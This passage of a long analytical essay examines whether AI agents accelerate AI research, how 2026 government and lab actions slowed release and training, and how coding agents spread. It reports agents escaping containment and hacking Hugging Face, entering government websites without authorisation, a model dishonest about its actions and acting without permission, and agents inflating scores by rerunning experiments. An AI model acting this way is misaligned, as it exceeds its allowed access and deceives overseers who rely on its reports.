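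Serious errors can also slow a laboratory down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by another 59% within a week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Safety precautions therefore limited the feedback loop inside the company, much as Narayanan and Kapoor say safety does outside, but these precautions mostly redirected the research.

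### What Anthropic measured

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Narayanan says in the AI as Normal Technology keynote that coding is perhaps a third of software engineering. By Amdahl's law, making a third of the work eight times as fast makes the whole job only 1.4 times as fast. But in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

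Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These gains depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows very rapid progress on work that a program can check.

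Anthropic tested its models' judgement using records of its own researchers' sessions, which outsiders can't easily get. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models each session up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

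Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the human did badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview would win 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, and a fraction *w* of all moments are weak, its overall rate is:

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

This is above one half only if *w* is more than about 0.68. So Mythos Preview would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely. The improvement between models is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments.

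### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI studied the tasks that its researchers actually gave to agents. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers the following estimates, which EconoTimes summarised:

| Work that agents finished without human help | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Tasks that would take four to eight hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
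| Watching training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Suppose agents complete 60% of tidy tasks and 10% of messy ones. If 26% of the tasks are tidy, the agents succeed 23% of the time. If researchers learn to delegate better and 72% are tidy, the success rate rises to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI reported in September that staff were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the true improvement could be larger than it looks.

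Success is also hard to measure. In the September study, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes. Even when tasks of four to eight hours succeeded, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of them.

These agents are still a long way from running a research team. In September, OpenAI sorted their output using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities. Agents did more of every kind of work than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Narayanan had told Cotra that he would change his mind if this kind of internal evidence showed AI systems working as team leads, and so far it doesn't.

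Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in seeming close to a breakthrough. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train". But the companies also published many of the caveats above, which they could have left out if they only wanted to impress investors.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI, which doesn't build frontier models, tested whether AI agents could invent a new way to train language models. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The goal was to match the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

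GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seemed to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

Both agents hid this by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. This works because scores vary by chance. If they vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average run. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check all their results, which would take up much of the time the agents saved.

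The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. So the agents had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

This is only one paper, and Epoch chose it because it had succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, and a person with the same budget might have done no better.

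An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 produced a much more favorable result. Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

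The two results are compatible because Anthropic compared its agents with a week's work by two people, while Epoch compared agents with a finished paper that was good enough to become a target. Both also gave the agents a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research questions, and those agents did worse still.

### Where the loop loses force

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help build their successors but doubts that this will make progress take off. He argues that strong recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each round produces a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes.

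Lambert expects losses for several reasons. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Each extra agent also helps less, because similar models produce similar ideas. A researcher can direct three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Full-scale experiments are also so expensive that executives will keep arguing over who gets the computing power.

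Some of Anthropic's experience supports this. Engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. The company is trying to remove the review bottleneck with an automated Claude reviewer. It estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai, leaving the rest for people to catch.

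Anthropic is more optimistic because it thinks great insights matter less than people suppose. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Lambert agrees about the engineering, so they mostly disagree about whether the gains build on one another.

A simple example shows why current data can't settle it. Suppose the first generation of AI helpers raises the speed of research from 1 to 1.5. The next generations could add the same amount each time, 20% less each time or 20% more each time:

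| Gain from each new generation | Speed after two generations | Speed after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% smaller than the last | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| The same | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% larger than the last | 2.1 | 14.0 |

In the first case, the speed never exceeds 3.5, no matter how many generations follow. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which is consistent with all three cases.

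Only one of the losses Lambert describes comes even partly from slow adoption by customers. He points out that people don't always find a model with a lower measured error more useful. A laboratory needs users to find out whether they do, and its own staff can stand in for only some of them.

### What changed in Narayanan's position

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor didn't rule out recursive self-improvement, but thought it more likely that AI would gradually do more of the work, with no single moment of arrival. In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander wrote that smooth progress can still be extremely fast.

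By July 2026, Narayanan was asking an audience of AI researchers to suppose that a company achieved recursive self-improvement within a year, and said that it "is achievable in the lab". He argued that people wrongly treat it as the first step in an automatic sequence. In the AI as Normal Technology transcript he separates four dimensions of progress, and says that none implies any of the others:

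| Dimension | What it would mean | What Narayanan expects |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI system builds its own successor | Possible in a laboratory, with early gains in things a program can check |
| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across many mental abilities | A long way off, partly because nobody knows how to test creativity |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work | Models are already good enough, but firms need decades to adapt |
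| Superintelligence | AI far outperforms people, including people who use AI | Unlikely in many tasks, because some have natural limits and people will use better tools too |

Narayanan now takes the first of these more seriously and doubts the rest for a different reason. The economic argument hasn't changed, but the 2025 essay emphasised herding among researchers, while the keynote emphasises creativity.

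The separation is convincing for economic effects but less convincing for capability. A system that could replace the world's AI researchers would already have a large part of what Narayanan says is missing, though an automated search through small design changes doesn't imply humanlike AI. The forecasters also need only the weaker claim that faster AI research would find the missing abilities sooner, not that one dimension implies another. The keynote gives little reason to reject that weaker claim.

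### What a laboratory can learn from its own work

Much then depends on whether experience inside a laboratory prepares a model for work elsewhere. In a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra described how ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of long, realistic examples a model needs to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer from ten million to 10,000. The figures were illustrative, but a laboratory with a research staff of 1,000 could collect 10,000 examples of AI research in less than a week. At OpenAI's August rate, that staff would generate 3,100 agent-workdays every working day. The researchers who assigned the work could also point out what was wrong with it.

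AI companies also employ people in ordinary jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output with ChatGPT and Codex in June 2026 as in November 2025. An AI company can therefore learn something about contracts, recruitment and accounts from its own staff. But its lawyers don't handle divorces or murder trials, and its staff know far more than most customers about getting good results from a model. It also has no hospital wards, so for work like that it would still need outside experts or users, unless the skills its models learned from other work carried over.

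## Whether institutions can slow the laboratories

An AI company can learn from its own staff's work only while nobody stops it. In 2025 Alexander wrote in the AI Futures Project reply that "AI labs are not heavily regulated". But during 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI repeatedly interrupted its own work.

Institutions can slow the laboratories in four ways. Stopping training holds back capability directly. Limits on a laboratory's internal use of a model slow the research the model would have helped with. Limits on release keep a finished model from customers, and limits on building data centres reduce the computing power available for training a year or more later. Governments in 2026 mostly acted on release, which has the weakest connection to capability.

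### What the US government did in June

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement for developing or releasing models.

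Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, using export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

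The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

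OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, which argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in Lawfare that October, pointed out that the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

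The legal basis for delaying a release is weak. The law and policy site Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But Anthropic complied within hours and OpenAI agreed to a mere request, so the government could delay a release without first winning in court.

Alexander's premise therefore no longer holds for release, but it still mostly holds for training. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that covers its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Those rules mainly cover assessing and disclosing serious risks, and they don't require a company to get permission before starting a training run.

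The June directive did restrict internal use, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that one of the company's leading scientists lost access. A ban like that could seriously damage research if it lasted, since many AI researchers in America are foreign. This one lasted less than three weeks and didn't stop American staff from using the models.

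### How OpenAI slowed itself

The interruptions to training came from inside OpenAI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during a safety exercise in the summer, more than a thousand of the company's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to find answers to their assignment. The reporter Deepa Seetharaman writes that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks.

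On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later it announced a pause in its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

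In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The following week the company gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

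GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was dishonest about what it had done more often than its predecessor. It also more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

| Case in 2026 | Training | Internal use | Release |
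|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not restricted | Closed to foreign staff | Stopped for 19 days |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Not restricted | Not restricted | Limited for about two weeks |
| Pause after the Hugging Face attack | Much of it stopped for two weeks | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported |
| Precautions with GPT-6 Astra | Largest planned run paused | Paused where security was too weak | Delayed for extra tests |
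| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Separate pause the week before | No limit reported | Cancelled |

None of these cases affected the construction of data centres. A cancelled release also need not hold its developer back much. After GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, OpenAI turned to later models that it expected to be more capable, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November.

OpenAI's restraint is good evidence that a laboratory can slow down, but weak evidence that laboratories in general will. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so it has a strong reason to keep the pause short.

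Poor behaviour by AI models could slow the laboratories for longer. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff can use it internally, so a capable model that deceives its users might be unavailable to the company's researchers as well as its customers. If each new generation took longer to pass, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would slow down, even if no regulator intervened.

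### Whether a late release delays the next model

Suppose a company takes three months to build a model and then holds it back for a month before release. If it works on the next model in the meantime, it still finishes four a year, and the public gets each one a month late. Capability grows as fast as before but is harder to see. If the company can't start the next model until the last one is released, each cycle takes four months, and it finishes three a year.

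Whether restricting use slows a laboratory depends on how much its next model needs from customers. Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation, and one way they could do so is by cutting off user feedback. If Cursor had lost its users for 19 days, it would have missed about 90 of its five-hour training rounds. But most laboratories retrain a large model much less often. Anthropic could collect in July the feedback it missed in June and still have it in time for a later model.

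Lost revenue could matter more, but Anthropic kept selling its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. It was preparing to go public, and Fortune (2026) reports that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Futures tied to its expected share price fell 3% on Hyperliquid, a trading platform, according to IBTimes UK. That is about $29 billion at the funding-round valuation, but these traders evidently didn't expect the ban to cripple the company. A year-long ban would be more serious, because investors fund training partly in the expectation of later sales.

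Holding a model back can even help training, since the chips used to serve models can often train them too. Anthropic had planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of computing power, then kept it for the more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the reversal to competition from GPT-5.6 and wondered whether it would force Anthropic to cut back on training. If a company uses half its chips for training and a tenth to serve its newest model, withdrawing that model could give it 20% more computing power for training, provided customers don't switch to the company's other models. In practice many would switch, so the gain would be smaller.

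Delaying a release by a few weeks therefore mostly hides capability from the public. Controls that apply only to release make the hidden progress that Cotra feared somewhat more likely. Early government access helps officials, but it gives no one else information about what the models can do.

### Data centres and electricity

Limiting the construction of data centres also limits training, because a laboratory can't use chips that it has nowhere to plug in. A new data centre usually needs planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid. An owner who installs gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid typically needs an air-pollution permit as well. Local residents can object at several of these stages.

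When one place refuses a data centre, the project usually moves elsewhere, since a model trained in Texas works just as well in Ohio. Opposition therefore has to be widespread to slow the whole industry. It already crosses party lines. Axios reports that Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing strategist, both oppose data centres. This opposition doesn't depend on slow adoption, because someone can use a chatbot every day and still fight a data centre planned near their home.

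In March 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which sent it to the commerce committee. The bill would halt the construction or upgrading of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It has not become law.

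Even if data-centre construction stopped completely, AI capabilities would keep growing, but more slowly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory's stock of chips doubles each year and better methods triple what each chip can achieve. Its effective computing power then grows sixfold a year, and would still grow threefold with no new chips. Measured in doublings per year, that is about 61% of the earlier pace (log 3 / log 6). The real slowdown could be greater, because researchers also need chips to find better methods. The laboratory could offset some of it by moving chips in its existing data centres from serving customers to training.

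### Proposals to ban some kinds of training

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", that could easily be modified to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. All advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

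The bill would slow training itself, but its definition is very broad. Today's models already match people at many cognitive tasks, and *Reason* magazine's November article on the bill had a headline about criminalising today's AI. The bill had not become law by early December. *Reason* also reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement.

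The narrower ban targets the step on which the forecasters' fast scenario depends, but the line would be hard to draw. People at AI companies still choose the goals and review some of the code, and a law would have to specify how much of that work they must keep doing. Inspectors would need access inside the company to check compliance.

Lawmakers could use computing power as a simpler trigger, because companies know roughly how much a training run will need before they start. But Tech Policy Press points out that a developer can stay below the threshold and then add abilities through further training that needs little computing power. Better algorithms also let later models do more with the same amount of computing. Inspectors could use a threshold to decide where to look, but they would still have to test the models.

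### The case for resilience instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have a more basic objection to making slower capability growth the main defence. They write in their November 2026 announcement that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume, as its chief executives do, that superintelligence would remove every human and organisational bottleneck. Anyone who believes that will naturally see stopping the technology as the main way to stay safe.

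Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding misuse and accidents. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. But they criticize people who treat preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

The Fable 5 affair supports their point about availability. If Anthropic's tests were right, removing its model did little to stop anyone from finding the flaws in the Amazon report, because weaker models could find them too. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download. A government therefore can't rely on controlling the release of a few American products for protection.

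The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harm from AI arises at deployment. These agents did harm during a test, before any customer or regulator had a decision to make. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them, which supports the case for resilience. But slower and more careful work at OpenAI might also have stopped them, and only OpenAI knew that the test was happening.

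## Software engineering and other lightly regulated digital work

Governments can delay a model's release, but once a coding agent is on sale, little prevents a programmer from using it the same day. If adoption is slow even in software, regulation can't be the main reason.

### Why code spreads quickly

Nobody needs a licence to write software, and mistakes are easy to undo. Programmers keep their work in version-control systems that record every change, so if an agent ruins a file, they can restore the old version in seconds. Many projects also have automatic tests, which run the program on cases with known answers and flag wrong results. Programmers can therefore try out an agent's work without trusting it first.

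Programmers can also build their own tools. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, they can write a short program to catch it, whereas a nurse who dislikes the ward's software has to wait for the vendor to change it.

Evidence from other jobs fits this explanation. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of their main tasks they use AI for, then compared the answers with earlier predictions of where AI would be useful. Clerical workers used it less than predicted, perhaps because they have weaker technical skills and must follow compliance and privacy rules. Workers with a lot of autonomy tended to use it more than predicted.

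Even in software, companies adopt AI more slowly than individuals. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) describes firms that gather information, wait for security and legal approval, and run a small pilot before they buy a coding tool. Version control also can't undo every mistake, such as a leak of customers' data.

### Users, hours and work handed over

People can have access to an AI tool, use it occasionally, spend hours on it, or hand whole tasks over to it. Adoption in the same population can look fast by one of these measures and slow by another. In Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 survey figures, many people used AI but for few hours, and the pattern is much the same two years later. The first row below comes from FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) and the rest from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports a regular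 national survey.

| Measure, United States | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | More than half (September 2026) |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 60.8% (August 2026) |
| Workers who use it for their job | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Work hours spent using it | 5.3% (August 2026) |
| Work hours it saved | 2.1% (August 2026) |

If the workers who use AI have average hours, they use it for about 13% of their working time, or five hours of a 40-hour week, and it saves them about two hours. None of these figures measures how much work people hand over completely. Bick and colleagues found that in four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but for every task, at most 70% of the people who do it use AI.

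The tracker's estimate of the share of work hours spent using AI has grown by about 30% in two years, to 5.3%. It was 4.1% in 2024, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Comparing 5.3% with the 0.5–3.5% that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for 2024 would overstate the growth. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2% of workers used AI for their jobs in May, for 6.3% of all work hours. The fall to 5.3% by August is bigger than chance would usually produce with a few thousand respondents, but one summer quarter is not enough to establish a trend.

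Survey results also differ. The Washington Times (2026) reported that only one in four workers used generative AI on the job, according to a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025. The tracker's figure a month later was 40.7%. Gowder puts adoption among firms at about 18% at the end of 2025, based on a government business survey. Nine months of growth probably can't explain the whole gap between this and the "more than half" in the table. Paying for a product differs from reporting AI use in a survey, and the two sources may cover different kinds of firms.

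In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander doubts that hours of use matter much. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a whole tariff policy from one session with a chatbot. This is a fair point about AI's influence, but hours matter more for deployment feedback. Even 5.3% of American work hours is roughly 300 million hours a week, so the laboratories can't be short of ordinary office use in total, though they could be short of particular kinds.

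### How far coding agents have spread

AI adoption looks further along in software than in other work, but the same gap between measures appears there. Dubach (2026) collects three surveys in which 90% to 93% of developers used AI tools. In February 2026, only 22% to 29% of about 128,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub showed traces of coding agents, which do more than suggest the next line of code. That share is still very high for products that had existed only about a year.

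The share of the work done by AI is smaller still. In the same month, Claude Code wrote about 4% of all commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. That figure leaves out other coding agents and any Claude Code work that people didn't label. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to over 30 million commits. It attributed about 29% of functions from the US to AI, but estimated that AI had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

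All these figures date from early 2026 or before, so current figures are probably higher. Very large amounts of work per person are still unusual, even in an AI company's own project. Epoch AI estimated how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each day's contributions to OpenAI's public Codex repository without AI. Days with more than 24 hours' worth of work were a small but growing share of the total.

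### METR's trials and why they became harder to run

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. It recruited 16 open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

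Those tools are now out of date, and METR has tried to repeat the trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

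Becker and colleagues consider the new data unreliable because AI had become so popular with developers. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Others ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

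An experiment understates AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose there are 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all 100 tasks, AI saves 25 hours, or 25%. If developers hold back 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment includes 70 tasks and AI saves 10 hours, or about 14%.

It is hard to tell how much this matters in METR's case. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found an average speed-up of 6% in the data, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Even the larger gains weren't enormous, but the speed-up could have been greater for the tasks and developers missing from the trial. The refusals show that developers like working with AI, but in the first trial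 their liking for it was no guide to whether it saved them time.

Surveys have their own problems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. Part of the difference arises because AI makes some low-value work quick enough to do, such as building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a researcher days but adds little to the project. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the first trial's participants were, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample wasn't random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

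METR's newest study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and it didn't compare either model with no AI at all. It suggests that, at least on a task like this, a better model can help its users a great deal as soon as they get it, without years of reorganisation.

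### Deciding, executing and delivering

In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers to explain why programmers could take up agents so eagerly and still be as busy as before. Engineers first decide what to build by finding out what customers need and turning it into a plan. They then execute the plan by writing and debugging code. Finally, they deliver the result, which means testing it, fitting it into the customer's systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to answer for it when something goes wrong.

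Agents speed up only the middle layer, coding, which Dubach puts at 25–35% of the work. Narayanan adds that the other two layers may be growing, since more code means more decisions to make and more software to check. He compares the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

Two large studies that tracked code from writing to finished product support this account. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms that adopted agents at different times.

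| Stage | Developers in Demirer and colleagues' study | Firms in Chen and Stratton's study |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | Up 180% | Up 20% |
| Larger units of work | 50% more projects | 23% more submissions for review |
| Finished software | 30% more releases | No significant rise in completed tasks, and at most 12% |

The effects on commits differ so much partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm once it had adopted agents, including people who didn't use them. But in both studies, most of the extra code did not become extra software. Chen and Stratton attributed this to code review, in which a colleague checks changes before they go into the product. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes.

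Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found instead that reviews became faster and more permissive among 669 developers in 103 code repositories. The same happened in projects without agents, so agents probably weren't the cause. Developers who worked with agents tested more and wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes, which fits Narayanan's idea that effort moves from writing code to explaining and checking it.

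Demirer and colleagues express the bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. In the standard formula, output is

*Y* = (*a* × *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *H*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *X* is the amount of AI's input, *H* is the amount of human input, and *a* is the weight on AI's part. Suppose *a* is one third, human effort stays at 1, and AI's input rises from 1 to 2.8. With σ at 0.25, output grows by only about 14%, and unlimited AI input would add hardly anything more. With σ close to 1, output would grow by 41%. The 30% rise in releases lies between these two figures, so the example is too simple, but it shows how little extra code is worth when people can't keep up with it.

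However, an elasticity estimated from the tools of 2025 may not last. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. AI can learn to check code, and AI companies already use it for a share of their reviews. Deciding what a customer really wants looks harder for AI to learn, and a firm may always want a person to be accountable for the result. If so, the need for human involvement will limit how fast the firm can ship software, but its agents can keep getting better at writing it.

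### What has happened to engineers' jobs

Narayanan says the data completely contradict the idea that firms would need a tenth as many engineers if agents made each one ten times as productive. He and Kapoor examined layoffs that companies had attributed to AI, and in every case the company was under financial pressure and blaming AI gave it an easier story to tell. Narayanan also argues that cheaper work creates more demand. Radiologists adopted AI enthusiastically and their numbers have grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would be almost extinct within five years.

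Chen and Stratton looked for job losses directly. Firms' total employment didn't change measurably after they adopted agents, and the estimate rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a typical firm could have lost one engineer in ten without the study detecting it. The tighter estimate for all staff may not rule out that loss either. If engineers are a fifth of a company's employees, losing 10% of them reduces its staff by only 2%.

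The data also end in March 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The study compares firms that adopted agents with firms that hadn't yet, so it would miss a change that affected both, such as companies everywhere hiring fewer graduates because they expect AI to improve. The evidence counts strongly against mass replacement up to the spring of 2026, but it can't rule out smaller job losses, or losses since then.

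Demand also may not always grow to match supply. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps across four major marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. This may just be because people have limited time to spend on their phones. Narayanan expects much future software to serve a single team, so it would never appear in an app store. Still, if the public doesn't want more apps, engineers' jobs will have to depend on demand for software built for single teams.

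Narayanan expects some people to lose out. He says that demand for programmers, who only write and debug code, began to diverge over twenty years ago from demand for software engineers, who work on all three layers. He predicts the same split in more and more fields. Steady employment for engineers could therefore hide a decline in the jobs that agents do best.

### Doctors and lawyers who don't wait for permission

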